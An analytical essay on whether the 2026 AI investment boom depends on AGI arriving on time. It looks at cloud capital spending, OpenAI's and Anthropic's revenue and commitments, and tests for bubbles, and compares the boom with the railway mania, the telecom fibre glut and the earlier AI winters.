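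- How much of what the boom has built would still be useful, and cheap, five or ten years after a crash?
- Would the losses fall on shareholders who can bear them, or on banks, insurers and pension funds?
- Could the frontier labs keep their researchers and go on buying computing power if outside funding dried up for several years?
- Would a crash lead governments to restrict the AI companies, to rescue them, or to lose interest?
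- Does the money for AI safety research rise and fall with AI share prices?
- When a predicted date passes without AGI, do the public and politicians stop listening to warnings about AI, or only to the people who gave the date?

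## Whether the investment depends on AGI arriving on time

An AI data centre pays for itself if, over the life of its chips, customers pay more for its computing than the computing costs to provide. AI well short of AGI might earn that much, so the companies that built for AGI could survive if it misses the promised dates. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, however, argued in late 2025 that, on any conventional model, AI was attracting far more money than it could return, so the payoff would probably depend on whether transformative AGI arrived in the medium term. Revenue has since grown fast enough to weaken that argument for existing data centres, but the argument is still strong for the spending that companies have planned.

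### Spending and commitments

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total includes some unrelated items as well as data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, so the companies will pay it over a long period.

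Amazon planned capital expenditure of about $220 billion for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). These plans total up to about $740 billion, roughly 80% more than the $410 billion or so that the four companies spent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

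### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and owe

The two labs are among the largest buyers of this computing power, and they publish or leak enough figures to compare.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | Nearly 50% | 47% |
| Latest annualised revenue | About $50 billion (end of November) | About $81 billion (end of October) |
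| Adjusted operating margin, July to September | −109% | 15% |
| Funds at the end of September | Over $130 billion in cash | $146.6 billion, including a credit line |
| Commitments, mostly for computing | About $750 billion by the end of the decade | $900.9 billion, running to 2045 |

The figures for OpenAI's revenue come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Those for its cash and commitments come from *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean account of Wall Street Journal reporting. The figures for Anthropic's quarterly results and funds come from the amended share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

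OpenAI loses far more money. Its adjusted operating margin improved from −150% to −109% in the third quarter, according to *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* (杨, 2026), so it still spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Because revenue was growing, its dollar loss still rose from roughly $10 billion to roughly $11 billion. Paying its $750 billion evenly over the three or four years left in the decade would cost OpenAI about four or five times its present annualised revenue each year.

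Anthropic's $81 billion is annualised from about one month of revenue. The company multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscription fees (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). One strong month therefore raises the figure a good deal, and in October it rose about 14%. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four instead gives $68 billion.

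Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments is also less alarming than a comparison with one year's revenue suggests, because the payments stretch over nearly two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If the second sum includes the first, as it appears to, Anthropic owes an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Covering those payments alone would require revenue to rise by less than half from the October level, which is modest for a company that grew 47% in a single quarter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments outside the total.

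Anthropic is at risk because its costs are fixed while its income can fall. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). In June it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Amodei has said that the company plans its purchases around growth near the 10th percentile of possible outcomes, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. Outsiders can't check how pessimistic that scenario is.

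### A break-even calculation

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, give a simple condition for AI infrastructure to pay. Each year's revenue must cover a year's share of the purchase price, the running costs and the return that investors require:

revenue ≥ (capital expenditure ÷ useful life) + running costs + (required return × capital invested)

The following example applies the condition to one year's spending of $740 billion. The illustrative assumptions are that 60% of the money goes on chips that last five years and 40% on buildings that last twenty, that investors require an 8% annual return, and that half of revenue remains after running costs.

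1. The chips cost $444 billion. Over five years that is $88.8 billion a year.
2. The buildings cost $296 billion. Over twenty years that is $14.8 billion a year.
3. An 8% return on $740 billion is $59.2 billion a year.
4. These come to $162.8 billion. Since only half of revenue is left to pay them, revenue must be twice as large, or about $326 billion a year.

Small changes in the assumptions move the answer a long way.

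| Change to the example | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
| None | $326 billion |
| Chips last three years | $444 billion |
| Investors require 12% | $385 billion |
| 30% of revenue remains after running costs | $543 billion |

The method gives slightly high answers because it applies investors' return to the full purchase price even after customers have repaid part of it. With level payments, like those on a mortgage, the first answer falls to about $283 billion. The example also counts all four companies' capital expenditure as AI spending, although Amazon, for example, also spends on warehouses.

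A much larger problem is that $326 billion pays for only one year of building. If the companies spend $740 billion every year for five years, five sets of chips will be in service at once, and the industry will need about $1.6 trillion a year. Spending may well go higher. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs model in which AI-related capital expenditure rises from about $765 billion in 2026 to about $1.6 trillion in 2031.

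OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $131 billion in the autumn. If that grew 64% a year, the rate Warren and Gildea calculated would cover the next two years of data centres, it would reach $1.6 trillion in about five years. The comparison is rough because the data centres have other customers and the labs pass on only part of what they earn. In the second quarter Anthropic collected $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). OpenAI, by contrast, spends more than its customers pay it, and investors make up the difference. Some of the revenue that now seems to justify the data centres is therefore investors' money, which would disappear in a financing downturn.

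Sales of $1.6 trillion a year would probably require AI to do a large share of the work that companies now pay people to do. That is close to AGI by the definition in OpenAI's charter, though AI could reach such sales while still failing at many jobs. If progress were slow, companies could build fewer data centres. A missed timeline would then hurt chip sellers well before it made existing data centres unprofitable.

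### Kupperman's estimates and the growth of revenue

The investor Harris Kupperman made a similar calculation in August 2025. He estimated that the AI industry would need $160 billion of revenue a year for at least a decade to break even on its capital expenditure for 2025. According to Transformer, this was more than ten times what the industry then earned. Later that year he raised the figure to $320 billion or more, because AI data centres become obsolete quickly.

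If his second estimate refers to the roughly $410 billion that the four companies spent in 2025, it requires 78 cents of yearly revenue for each dollar invested, compared with 44 cents in the example above. The same formula gives 78 cents only if the chips last just three years and running costs take more than 60% of revenue. Each assumption is possible, but making both is pessimistic.

A commenter on Transformer's article asked why so many people thought such revenue was out of reach. By his count, the annualised revenue of companies selling AI directly had grown from under $10 billion to over $30 billion during 2025. He could imagine it rising to $75 billion, $150 billion, $250 billion and then $375 billion. If it stayed there for five more years, the ten-year total would be about $2.8 trillion, which is above Kupperman's first threshold of $1.6 trillion over a decade but below his second,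 $3.2 trillion.

Revenue has so far exceeded even the reader's path. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and passed $5 billion that August, the month of Kupperman's first estimate (Anthropic, 2025). It reached $47 billion in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026) and $81 billion in October. The combined annualised revenue of just two companies is now about 80% of Kupperman's first threshold and 40% of his second.

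The main weakness of this reply, as the reader conceded, is that the same revenue cannot pay for the data centres of both 2025 and 2026. If the revenue needed rises in proportion to spending, Kupperman's $320 billion becomes nearly $580 billion for 2026, on top of what 2025 requires. Still, annualised revenue has roughly quadrupled from the reader's figure of $30 billion while yearly spending has not quite doubled, so the gap is closing. Kupperman seems to have been right about how much revenue the industry would need but too pessimistic about how fast revenue could grow.

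### How economists test for a bubble

Economists usually define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future profits cannot justify. Wang and Chen propose a way to measure it in AI. An analyst estimates what a company is worth from its likely profits, then subtracts the natural logarithm of that estimate from the natural logarithm of the market price. They call the difference residual exuberance. If a share costs $150 and the estimate is $100 per share, the residual exuberance is 0.41. A value that stays high and keeps rising suggests a bubble.

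The estimate is the weak point because it depends heavily on the assumed profit margin, as OpenAI's target valuation of $1.25 trillion shows. If investors want a return of 10% a year and the market values OpenAI at 25 times its profits in five years, the company would by then have to be worth about $2 trillion and earn about $80 billion a year. If it keeps 30% of revenue as profit, its revenue must grow 40% a year from today's $50 billion. If competition holds the margin to 15%, revenue must grow about 61% a year. These assumptions are invented, and they ignore the new shares that OpenAI would have to sell to cover its losses. An analyst who expects a 30% margin might find no bubble where one who expects 15% finds a large one.

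A profit of $80 billion is not far below the $100 billion that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once used as their test of AGI. Investors who pay this price are therefore already counting on something close to AGI by that test, though not necessarily by the charter's definition.

Other tests use only prices. The best known, GSADF, checks whether a price rises faster the higher it already is. In an ordinary market the size of the last rise is a poor guide to the next one, but in a bubble each rise attracts buyers who cause a larger one. The test repeats this check over many periods with different start and end dates to estimate when a bubble began. A related method, LPPL, looks for growth that is faster than exponential, with swings that come closer together as a possible crash approaches. Both methods can wrongly flag a successful young company as a bubble. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew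 about sixteenfold in fourteen months, and a share price that followed it would also look explosive.

Wang and Chen recommend combining these tests with measures of hype, new share issues and whether the infrastructure pays for itself. They do not run the tests. Their conclusion that AI is a "real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics" is a judgement based on evidence published up to May 2026. They see the most danger in highly valued private labs, companies that sell thin products built on other firms' models, and speculative data centres. They see the least in the leading infrastructure suppliers, which already make large profits.

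Nvidia is the clearest example of such a supplier. Even allowing for the Huang affair, the autumn fall in its shares suggests that real profits do more to keep a company in business than to support its share price. Consistent with this, earlier research found that industries whose shares have risen sharply are more likely to crash, though their average returns afterwards are not necessarily lower.

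### Contracts that mention AGI

If lenders and suppliers had made their payments depend on AGI, a missed date could cause losses directly. The best-known contract tied to AGI was between Microsoft and OpenAI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, it gained rights to OpenAI's technology that excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board could decide when the company had achieved it. Microsoft could therefore have lost access to the most valuable result of its investment.

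In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms. An independent panel of experts would have to confirm any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Microsoft would have rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models made after AGI, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Under these terms, a delay in reaching AGI would have meant that OpenAI paid Microsoft for longer.

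Under terms OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in April 2026, a declaration of AGI no longer determines how long OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft. The payments continue until 2030 regardless of technical progress, up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

The Information reported in February 2026 that $35 billion of Amazon's planned $50 billion investment in OpenAI could depend on OpenAI either going public or reaching AGI. If that condition still applies, OpenAI could meet it by going public, without reaching AGI. OpenAI has put off any listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times, so a delayed listing may matter more to this investment than a delay in AGI.

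Anthropic's large supply contracts create the opposite risk, because it owes the money whatever happens to the technology. Tully found seven contracts worth $630 billion in Anthropic's first prospectus, and the company cannot cancel about 70% of that amount. It told investors it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. A late AGI would put it in breach only if customers also stopped buying enough of the AI it already sells.

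### Revenue and price data that would decide the matter

The most useful figure over the next two years will be revenue growth from customers whose spending AI suppliers don't fund. Amazon and Alphabet both own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Ehsan notes that some of what they invest comes back to them as cloud revenue, which makes it hard to tell how much demand would exist without the investment. If revenue from other customers kept growing by about 64% a year, the data centres now under construction could pay for themselves without AGI. If that revenue grew much more slowly, many of them could not, however good the models were.

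Evidence from customers is mixed. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that the consultancy Bain published a survey of nearly 1,000 companies in June 2026 and wrote that after they invested in AI, "the value didn't arrive". Sam Altman called companies' worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Yet Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by more than 70% between May and October. Either the disappointed companies were not its main customers, or they complained and kept paying. Renewal rates would show which explanation is right, especially for customers whose contracts set a minimum spend.

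Prices matter as much as sales. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion, about a tenth less than it would have without them. If competition forces prices down faster than computing costs fall, AI could do more and more useful work while its makers earn little from it, even after AGI arrives.

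The rental price of older chips would settle another part of the dispute. If customers still pay well to rent four-year-old chips, the five-year life assumed in the example is reasonable. Otherwise, the yearly revenue needed for $740 billion of spending rises towards $444 billion.

If revenue across the industry rises only when a much better model appears, the investment depends on steady technical progress, even if it does not depend on AGI. OpenAI's flat autumn raises this possibility. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) linked the slowdown to a weak reception for the company's newest model, and 박 reports that neither individuals nor businesses increased their spending as much as OpenAI had expected, though some of those customers may have gone to Anthropic. Monthly sales figures for each model after its release would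 show how long customers keep increasing their spending on AI that has stopped improving.

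## How railway, telecom and earlier AI booms ended

Nobody will know for years whether customers will pay enough to cover the cost of the data centres now under construction, but earlier booms have already ended. Railway and telecom investors also paid for expensive construction before the customers arrived, and AI researchers lost funding in the 1980s after promising too much. The useful questions about each case are what promoters promised, why people stopped believing them, who lost money, what remained and how long recovery took.

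### The British railway mania

In 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway, and many observers thought the network was nearly complete. Then good harvests and low interest rates gave investors money to spare, just as existing lines began to pay higher dividends. Promoters promised that new lines would pay well too. Parliament had to approve each line because builders needed legal power to buy land from unwilling owners. It approved 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, according to Andrew Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010).

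In 1847, the peak year, railway construction took up 6.7% of Britain's gross domestic product (GDP), according to *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain* (Campbell and Turner, 2015). Four large cloud companies planned to spend about $740 billion in 2026, some of it abroad. That total equals a little over 2% of US GDP.

Railway shares peaked in July 1845 and crashed that October, when investors saw how many rival lines promoters were proposing. Prices then fell for four years and lost 64% in all. But construction spending kept rising for two years after the crash. Investors had bought shares in instalments, according to the website Railway Mania, and the companies kept demanding payments as they built. Even in 1850 they spent more than in any year before 1845, because a half-built line would earn nothing. AI companies have also made commitments years ahead, so a fall in their share prices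 is a poor guide to when construction will stop.

Promoters were wrong about costs and demand, though not wildly wrong about either. By Odlyzko's estimates, construction cost about 50% more than planned, revenue came in 30% to 40% lower, and running costs took half of revenue instead of 40%. The errors multiplied:

1. Suppose a company planned to spend £100 and earn the officially projected 7% a year. If it kept 60% of revenue as profit, it needed revenue of £11.67.
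2. It actually spent £150 and took in £7.58, which is 35% less than planned.
3. It kept half of that, or £3.79, for a return of 2.5%.

Any one of these errors alone would have left a return of at least 4.5%. The result is close to the average dividend that Campbell and Turner report for the end of 1850, 2.7% of the capital invested. Dividends had averaged 7.0% in 1847 and had not come near that level again by 1870.

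Most of the losers were individuals who held ordinary shares. Charlotte Brontë's shares, issued at £50, rose to £120 and then fell to £20. Charles Darwin's main holding fell about 55% from its peak. People who held bonds or preference shares, which companies had to pay first, almost always did well. Transformer reports Odlyzko's view that major banks escaped and that the wider economy did not suffer too badly. But Britain had a severe financial panic in the autumn of 1847, which many people at the time blamed partly on the railways' demand for money. It ended after the government told the Bank of England to break the legal limit on its lending.

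Companies had opened about 60% of the authorised railway miles by 1852. Nearly all the new lines carried enough traffic to cover their running costs, and passengers gained a choice of routes at lower fares. The network was inefficient, though Odlyzko (2016) thinks central planners in the 1840s would probably have done worse.

### Why sensible people overbuilt

Campbell and Turner compare the railway managers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off. Suppose two railways each have a monopoly in their own region. If neither expands, both keep their profits. But if one expands, it takes traffic from the other, so each has a reason to expand whether or not its rival does. Both end up with more track and lower fares.

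In 1843 the London and South Western had the only line from London to Southampton. By 1850 passengers could make most of the journey on the rival Great Western, adding only eight miles. Across the country, 67% of the stretches of line open in 1843 had no alternative route that year, but by 1850 the share had fallen to 18%. Campbell and Turner find that the companies most exposed to competition expanded the most, and that larger networks earned higher returns in 1850. They had profit figures for only 17 companies, and stronger companies may have found it easier to grow. Still, their evidence makes it plausible that managers overbuilt without being foolish. A cloud company that fears losing customers to a rival is in a similar position, even if its managers doubt that AGI is close.

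Historians disagree about whether the railway investors were foolish. Odlyzko thinks they were, because in October 1846 the science writer Dionysius Lardner published a widely read survey showing that the industry as a whole would earn very little, yet investors kept paying for two more years. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, finds that the market priced railway shares consistently with other shares, after allowing for short-term growth. Investors forecast the next dividends well but could not predict the later fall. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, also reject the idea that the typical buyer was a gullible amateur. The two views are partly compatible, since investors can be right about the next two years and still miss a glut that arrives in the fourth. Anthropic's revenue growth in 2026 is likewise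 weak evidence about what its computing will earn in 2030.

An earlier railway boom, in the mid-1830s, rewarded its investors. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calls it giant, wildly speculative and successful. The cost of those lines rose from about £50 million to £75 million, and in 1841 railway newspapers were printing letters expressing doubt that railways could be profitable at all. Two years later dividends had risen and the doubters looked wrong. Investors in the 1840s therefore largely ignored the doubters, most of whom by then questioned whether the country could find the money and labour to build the lines rather than whether enough passengers would use them. Odlyzko adds that sceptics usually warn too early and lose credibility before the crash. Kupperman underestimated AI revenue in 2025, but later warnings like his could still be right.

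### Telecoms and the traffic that never came

In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid optical fibre across the United States because they expected internet traffic to double every three or four months. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce published the best-known version of this claim, that traffic doubled every 100 days, and attributed the estimate to UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers. *off-topic* (Odlyzko, 2010), a message to a mailing list of network engineers, traced the department's source to a paper by the software company Inktomi, which had credited UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. Three days later, also in *off-topic*, Odlyzko (2010) explained that O'Dell and a colleague had mostly been talking about the capacity of UUNET's own network, not total internet traffic. UUNET did little to correct the claim, and in September 2000 its chief operating officer said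 that internet usage had been doubling every three months for five years.

Odlyzko's *Internet growth* showed, shortly before the crash was complete, that simple arithmetic would have disproved the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. At that rate, traffic grows 16-fold in a year and about 17 million-fold in six. The main US internet links carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Six years of such growth would have meant about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, for each of 500 million users, most of whom had modems that could send at most 28,000. Traffic did grow that fast briefly in 1995 and 1996, but before and afterwards it roughly doubled each year.

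Carriers also applied the internet's growth rate to the whole network, although the internet was a small part of it. Odlyzko's December 2002 slides, *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, give the shares and growth rates below. The last column shows what four years of growth at those rates would produce.

| Use of US long-distance networks | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size after four years (1997 total = 100) |
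|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Private lines and other business data | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Telephone calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| All uses | 100% | | 399 |

Demand therefore grew about fourfold, which matches Odlyzko's estimate. Over the same four years, carriers increased the amount of fibre fivefold, and new equipment that sent many colours of light down a single strand raised each fibre's capacity about a hundredfold, so total capacity rose about 500-fold. Much of the glut came from the better equipment, because without it supply would have grown only a little faster than demand.

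AI could produce a glut in the same way if chips and models became more efficient much faster than people found new uses for them. According to Storm's figures, this had not yet happened by August 2025, because typical business queries had lengthened faster than prices had fallen.

Several fibre companies went bankrupt, and those that survived lost 90% or more of their value. About 300,000 technology workers lost their jobs within two years, according to *Caution and Opportunity* (Wu, 2025), a Duke University blog article. Telecom companies could no longer raise money. The Nasdaq did not regain its peak until 2015. Internet traffic kept roughly doubling each year through the crash. By late 2002 Odlyzko was advising people to think of long-distance fibre as free.

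### What AI data centres would leave behind

Railways and fibre were useful for decades after their investors had lost their money. Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard Business School, told Transformer in 2025 that he doubts AI data centres will stay useful for as long. Companies building data centres for training AI may expect them to last only three to five years. The chips are very good at arithmetic but inefficient at most other work, such as storing or backing up files. Many of the sites are also far from users, because builders looked for cheap land and power. A telephone-directory printing plant in Chicago became a data centre, but Greenstein finds it much harder to imagine a second use for a data centre in the middle of Louisiana.

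The objection about distance is the weakest. One of Transformer's readers noted that a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took about 530 milliseconds to begin an answer. Distance matters for live translation and conversation but hardly for writing a report. A remote site built for training could therefore serve customers if its chips were still worth running.

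Perez objects that data centres are not infrastructure. In her view, a railway or telegraph line gives every business it reaches access to more customers, while an AI data centre adds production capacity, like an expensive steel plant or hydroelectric plant. AI companies reach their customers over the existing internet.

Her argument is about who benefits, not how long a data centre lasts, since a hydroelectric plant can run for many decades. If a steel company goes bankrupt, its cheap plant may give everybody cheap steel, but only while the plant works. Together, her account and Greenstein's suggest that an AI crash would leave a few years of cheap computing.

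The usual reply is that the chips are only part of the investment. Wu argues that data centres push power companies to make grids more flexible and build cleaner power sources, both of which would remain after a crash. His example is an Oracle data centre in Arizona that can cut its power consumption when the grid is under strain. Margaret O'Mara, a historian at the University of Washington, told Transformer that the infrastructure would "be worth something to someone in the longer term".

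The earlier break-even example, in which companies spent $444 billion on chips and $296 billion on buildings, gives a rough idea of how much this reply matters. Suppose that five years after a crash the chips are worthless and a buyer gets the buildings for a tenth of their original cost, about $30 billion. If chip prices have not changed, the buyer still has to spend $444 billion on new chips. The total is 36% less than the cost of building everything new. A buyer of a finished fibre network on the same terms would save nearly 90%, not counting the equipment at each end.

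The saving could be worth more where new power connections are hard to get, because the buyer would also save years of waiting. But the buildings and grid connections are of no use for AI until someone can afford to fill the buildings with computing equipment, so their value depends on investors returning.

### ALPAC, Lighthill and the disputed winter of the 1970s

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI research and interest in it fall after promises fail. AI's founders made large promises from the start. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be able to do any job in an organisation. This was close to a promise of AGI by 1985, which was not met.

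Machine translation was the first part of AI to lose its funding. American military and intelligence agencies had paid for much of the research, but in 1966 a scientific panel called ALPAC published a report so critical of its progress that American funding dried up.

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council, which wanted grounds for withdrawing money from an AI laboratory in Edinburgh. He approved of industrial automation and research on the brain, but not of the attempt to combine them in a science of machine intelligence. According to *21st-Century AI* (Menzies, 2003), the report persuaded the British government to stop supporting AI at nearly all universities. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, objected in a debate that physicists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it. Lighthill replied that it was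 time to give up on turbulence too. Other researchers continued to study turbulence and made considerable progress.

In the same year the US Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, from funding work without a direct military purpose. ARPA had reportedly spent more on AI than all other funders combined, and most of the money had gone to MIT and Stanford. Congress acted because it feared that the military had too much influence over universities, a worry that arose from the Vietnam War. Research funding can therefore fall for political reasons, even if nobody has lost faith in the technology.

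The historian Thomas Haigh disputes the many accounts that call 1974 to 1980 the first AI winter (*There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, Communications of the ACM, December 2023). The main American society for AI researchers, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out. By mid-1978 it had 3,500, or one in eleven of the ACM's members. The international AI conference of 1977 drew nearly 1,000 people, and the term "artificial intelligence" appeared more and more often in English-language books throughout the decade.

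Membership costs little, so these figures are a better measure of interest than of funding. Haigh accepts that any cuts would have hurt most at a few elite laboratories, and he suggests that the idea of a first winter spread partly because researchers there later wrote the memoirs. He describes his figures as a first step. But if a winter requires both funding and interest to fall, the 1970s were not one.

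### Expert systems and the winter after them

In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), Haigh argues that the real AI winter came at the end of the 1980s. The boom before it rested on expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained from human specialists. An engineer interviewed a specialist, wrote the answers as rules, ran them on test cases and returned to the specialist whenever the program made a mistake. The computer maker DEC used one such program, XCON, to work out how to assemble the computers its customers ordered. The program began with 480 rules. By DEC's own account, it and a companion program together cut the company's costs by over $40 million annually.

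Investors funded a wave of new companies, some selling software and others selling expensive workstations with special processors for Lisp, the language in which many researchers wrote AI programs. Governments also spent money because they feared competition from Japan, whose Fifth Generation project aimed to build computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, who founded three AI companies, warned that Japan would overtake the United States unless Washington spent heavily on expert systems. In 1983 DARPA, formerly ARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative and promised Congress that it would produce self-driving military vehicles, among other things.

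At the largest American AI conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case that he called unlikely. In it, autonomous vehicles would fail within five years, Japan's Fifth Generation project would come to nothing, start-ups would collapse and nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI. Simon's 25-year forecast expired in 1985, while the boom was still growing, so the missed date cannot have caused the collapse by itself.

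The collapse had several causes. Customers had to hire new experts to maintain the rules in programs that were meant to replace experts. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff for this work, and few other companies could afford as many. The Lisp workstations were expensive but not much more powerful than newer computers, according to Aragon Research's *As AI Heats Up, Its Winters Are a Thing of the Past*. The blog *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2008) dates the collapse of their market to 1987. At the end of that year DARPA, which faced budget cuts, abandoned its self-driving vehicle. It then moved its computing money from AI to fast machines for numerical work. Japan's project ended in 1992 without reaching its goals.

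Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. University and company researchers developed both, and start-ups sold both in the same years. Database companies prospered, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses. Database software was useful to customers who had no specialists of their own, but expert systems were not. The same test applies to the companies that now complain about the cost of AI, because some may need so many people to check its work that it saves them little.

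New companies could no longer find investors, and researchers found grants much harder to get, which hurt graduate students and recent PhDs most. Haigh has seen no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that professors left the field in large numbers. By his count in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, bottomed out around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. South Korea had no AI winter in this period, and its AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

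### Hendler's conditions for a winter

The computer scientist James Hendler tried to explain the winter of the 1980s in *Avoiding Another AI Winter* (2008). Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, summarises the three conditions that Hendler thought had come together:

1. The US government cut its funding for AI in the 1970s. The effect came five to ten years later, because researchers first finished the projects that it had already approved.
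2. AI researchers "disowned" expert systems, which were succeeding in industry, and turned to problems on which they had made less progress. The field then received less credit for its successes.
3. Computers that could run AI became cheap and common, which weakened the groups that had controlled access to the expensive ones.

The funding condition fits the dates poorly. Cuts made in 1974 should have hurt between 1979 and 1984, when government money was starting to arrive in large amounts. The claim that researchers disowned a success is hard to reconcile with Haigh's account, in which customers abandoned expert systems because they cost too much to maintain. The hardware condition has the best support, since cheaper computers destroyed the market for Lisp machines.

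Hendler's point about delay may still hold for private money. Companies that already committed funds will keep building after investors lose interest, as the railway companies did, so the worst funding shortage could come several years after a crash. Cheap hardware would hurt the owners of expensive AI chips too, but help researchers who want to use AI.

### What survived, and under which names

McDermott also predicted that researchers would rename their projects, and many did. Companies went on automating decisions with rules but called it "business logic", and rule-based decisions also became central to network security. People who trained neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting many connections, mostly called their work machine learning or pattern recognition. Some of this naming predated the winter, because mainstream AI researchers had long before pushed neural networks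 out of the field. But the winter gave neural network researchers another reason to avoid the term "artificial intelligence".

The most successful work of these years came from outside the approach that had failed. IBM researchers taught computers to recognise speech by calculating which words tend to follow each other, without programming in any rules of grammar. IBM did not regard this as AI. By the end of the 1990s, ordinary computers could take dictation this way. From 1996, banks used neural networks from Bell Labs to read cheques. After DARPA cancelled the vehicle project that had funded them, Carnegie Mellon researchers kept developing self-driving vehicles. In 1995 their system steered a van for all but 52 of the 2,849 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while people worked the pedals.

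Some of this work later became part of the present boom. WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, was free to use by the early 2000s. *To have done with AI and Internet summer* (Galanos, 2023) describes how ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, drew on WordNet. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students won the ImageNet competition with a neural network that ran on graphics chips, and investors rushed to fund AI. Galanos argues that historians should stop dividing AI's past into winters and summers, partly because the division hides such links between AI and the internet.

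Haigh thinks AI research became more varied once people lost faith in the dominant approach. If investors lost faith in large language models, researchers with other ideas might likewise be taken more seriously, though they wouldn't necessarily get more money. But the length of the earlier AI winter is probably a poor guide to how long a new one would last. Neural networks needed far more data and computing power than researchers had in 1990, and extra funding could have supplied only part of that.

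### Does every technology follow the hype cycle?

The consultancy Gartner popularised the hype cycle, a diagram of a technology's visibility over time. Visibility rises sharply to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment", then climbs gradually to a lasting plateau as people learn what the technology is good for. If every technology followed this curve, an AI crash would be a stage on the way to success.

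Menzies applied the curve to AI in 2003. He placed expert systems at the peak, the AI winter in the trough and the AI of the early 2000s on the plateau. Conference attendance seemed to support him, because it had been stable since 1995 at well below its earlier peak. But AI did not stay on the plateau. By 2010 authors were mentioning it less than a third as often as at its peak, and then it entered a far larger boom. The curve has only one peak, so it cannot describe a second boom.

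Other cases also fit the curve badly. The expert systems industry never recovered. Haigh's account of relational databases contains no trough. Britain had a railway boom in the 1830s, a bigger one in the 1840s and another in the 1860s. The curve also combines usage and share prices, which can move in opposite directions. In the 1840s, railway passenger numbers rose 180% while share prices fell by about two-thirds.

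Menzies writes that a technology with something to offer will not stay in the trough of the hype cycle. This claim is almost impossible to refute, because anyone can say that a technology which stays there had nothing to offer. The curve also doesn't show how long the trough will last, which was a few years for the railways of the 1830s and about 25 for AI. It describes fairly well how attention often behaves, but investors cannot use it to predict whether a technology in the trough will recover.

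### Which case 2026 resembles

| | Railways, 1840s | Telecoms, 2000–02 | AI, 1966–74 | AI, late 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | New lines would pay as well as the old ones | Internet traffic would double every 100 days | Machines would translate, and soon do any human job | Rules would replace scarce experts, and vehicles would drive themselves |
| What broke the belief | Too many rival lines, then cuts in dividends | Demand grew fourfold and capacity 500-fold | Two critical official reports; a US law on military research also cut funding | High maintenance costs, cheaper computers, missed military goals |
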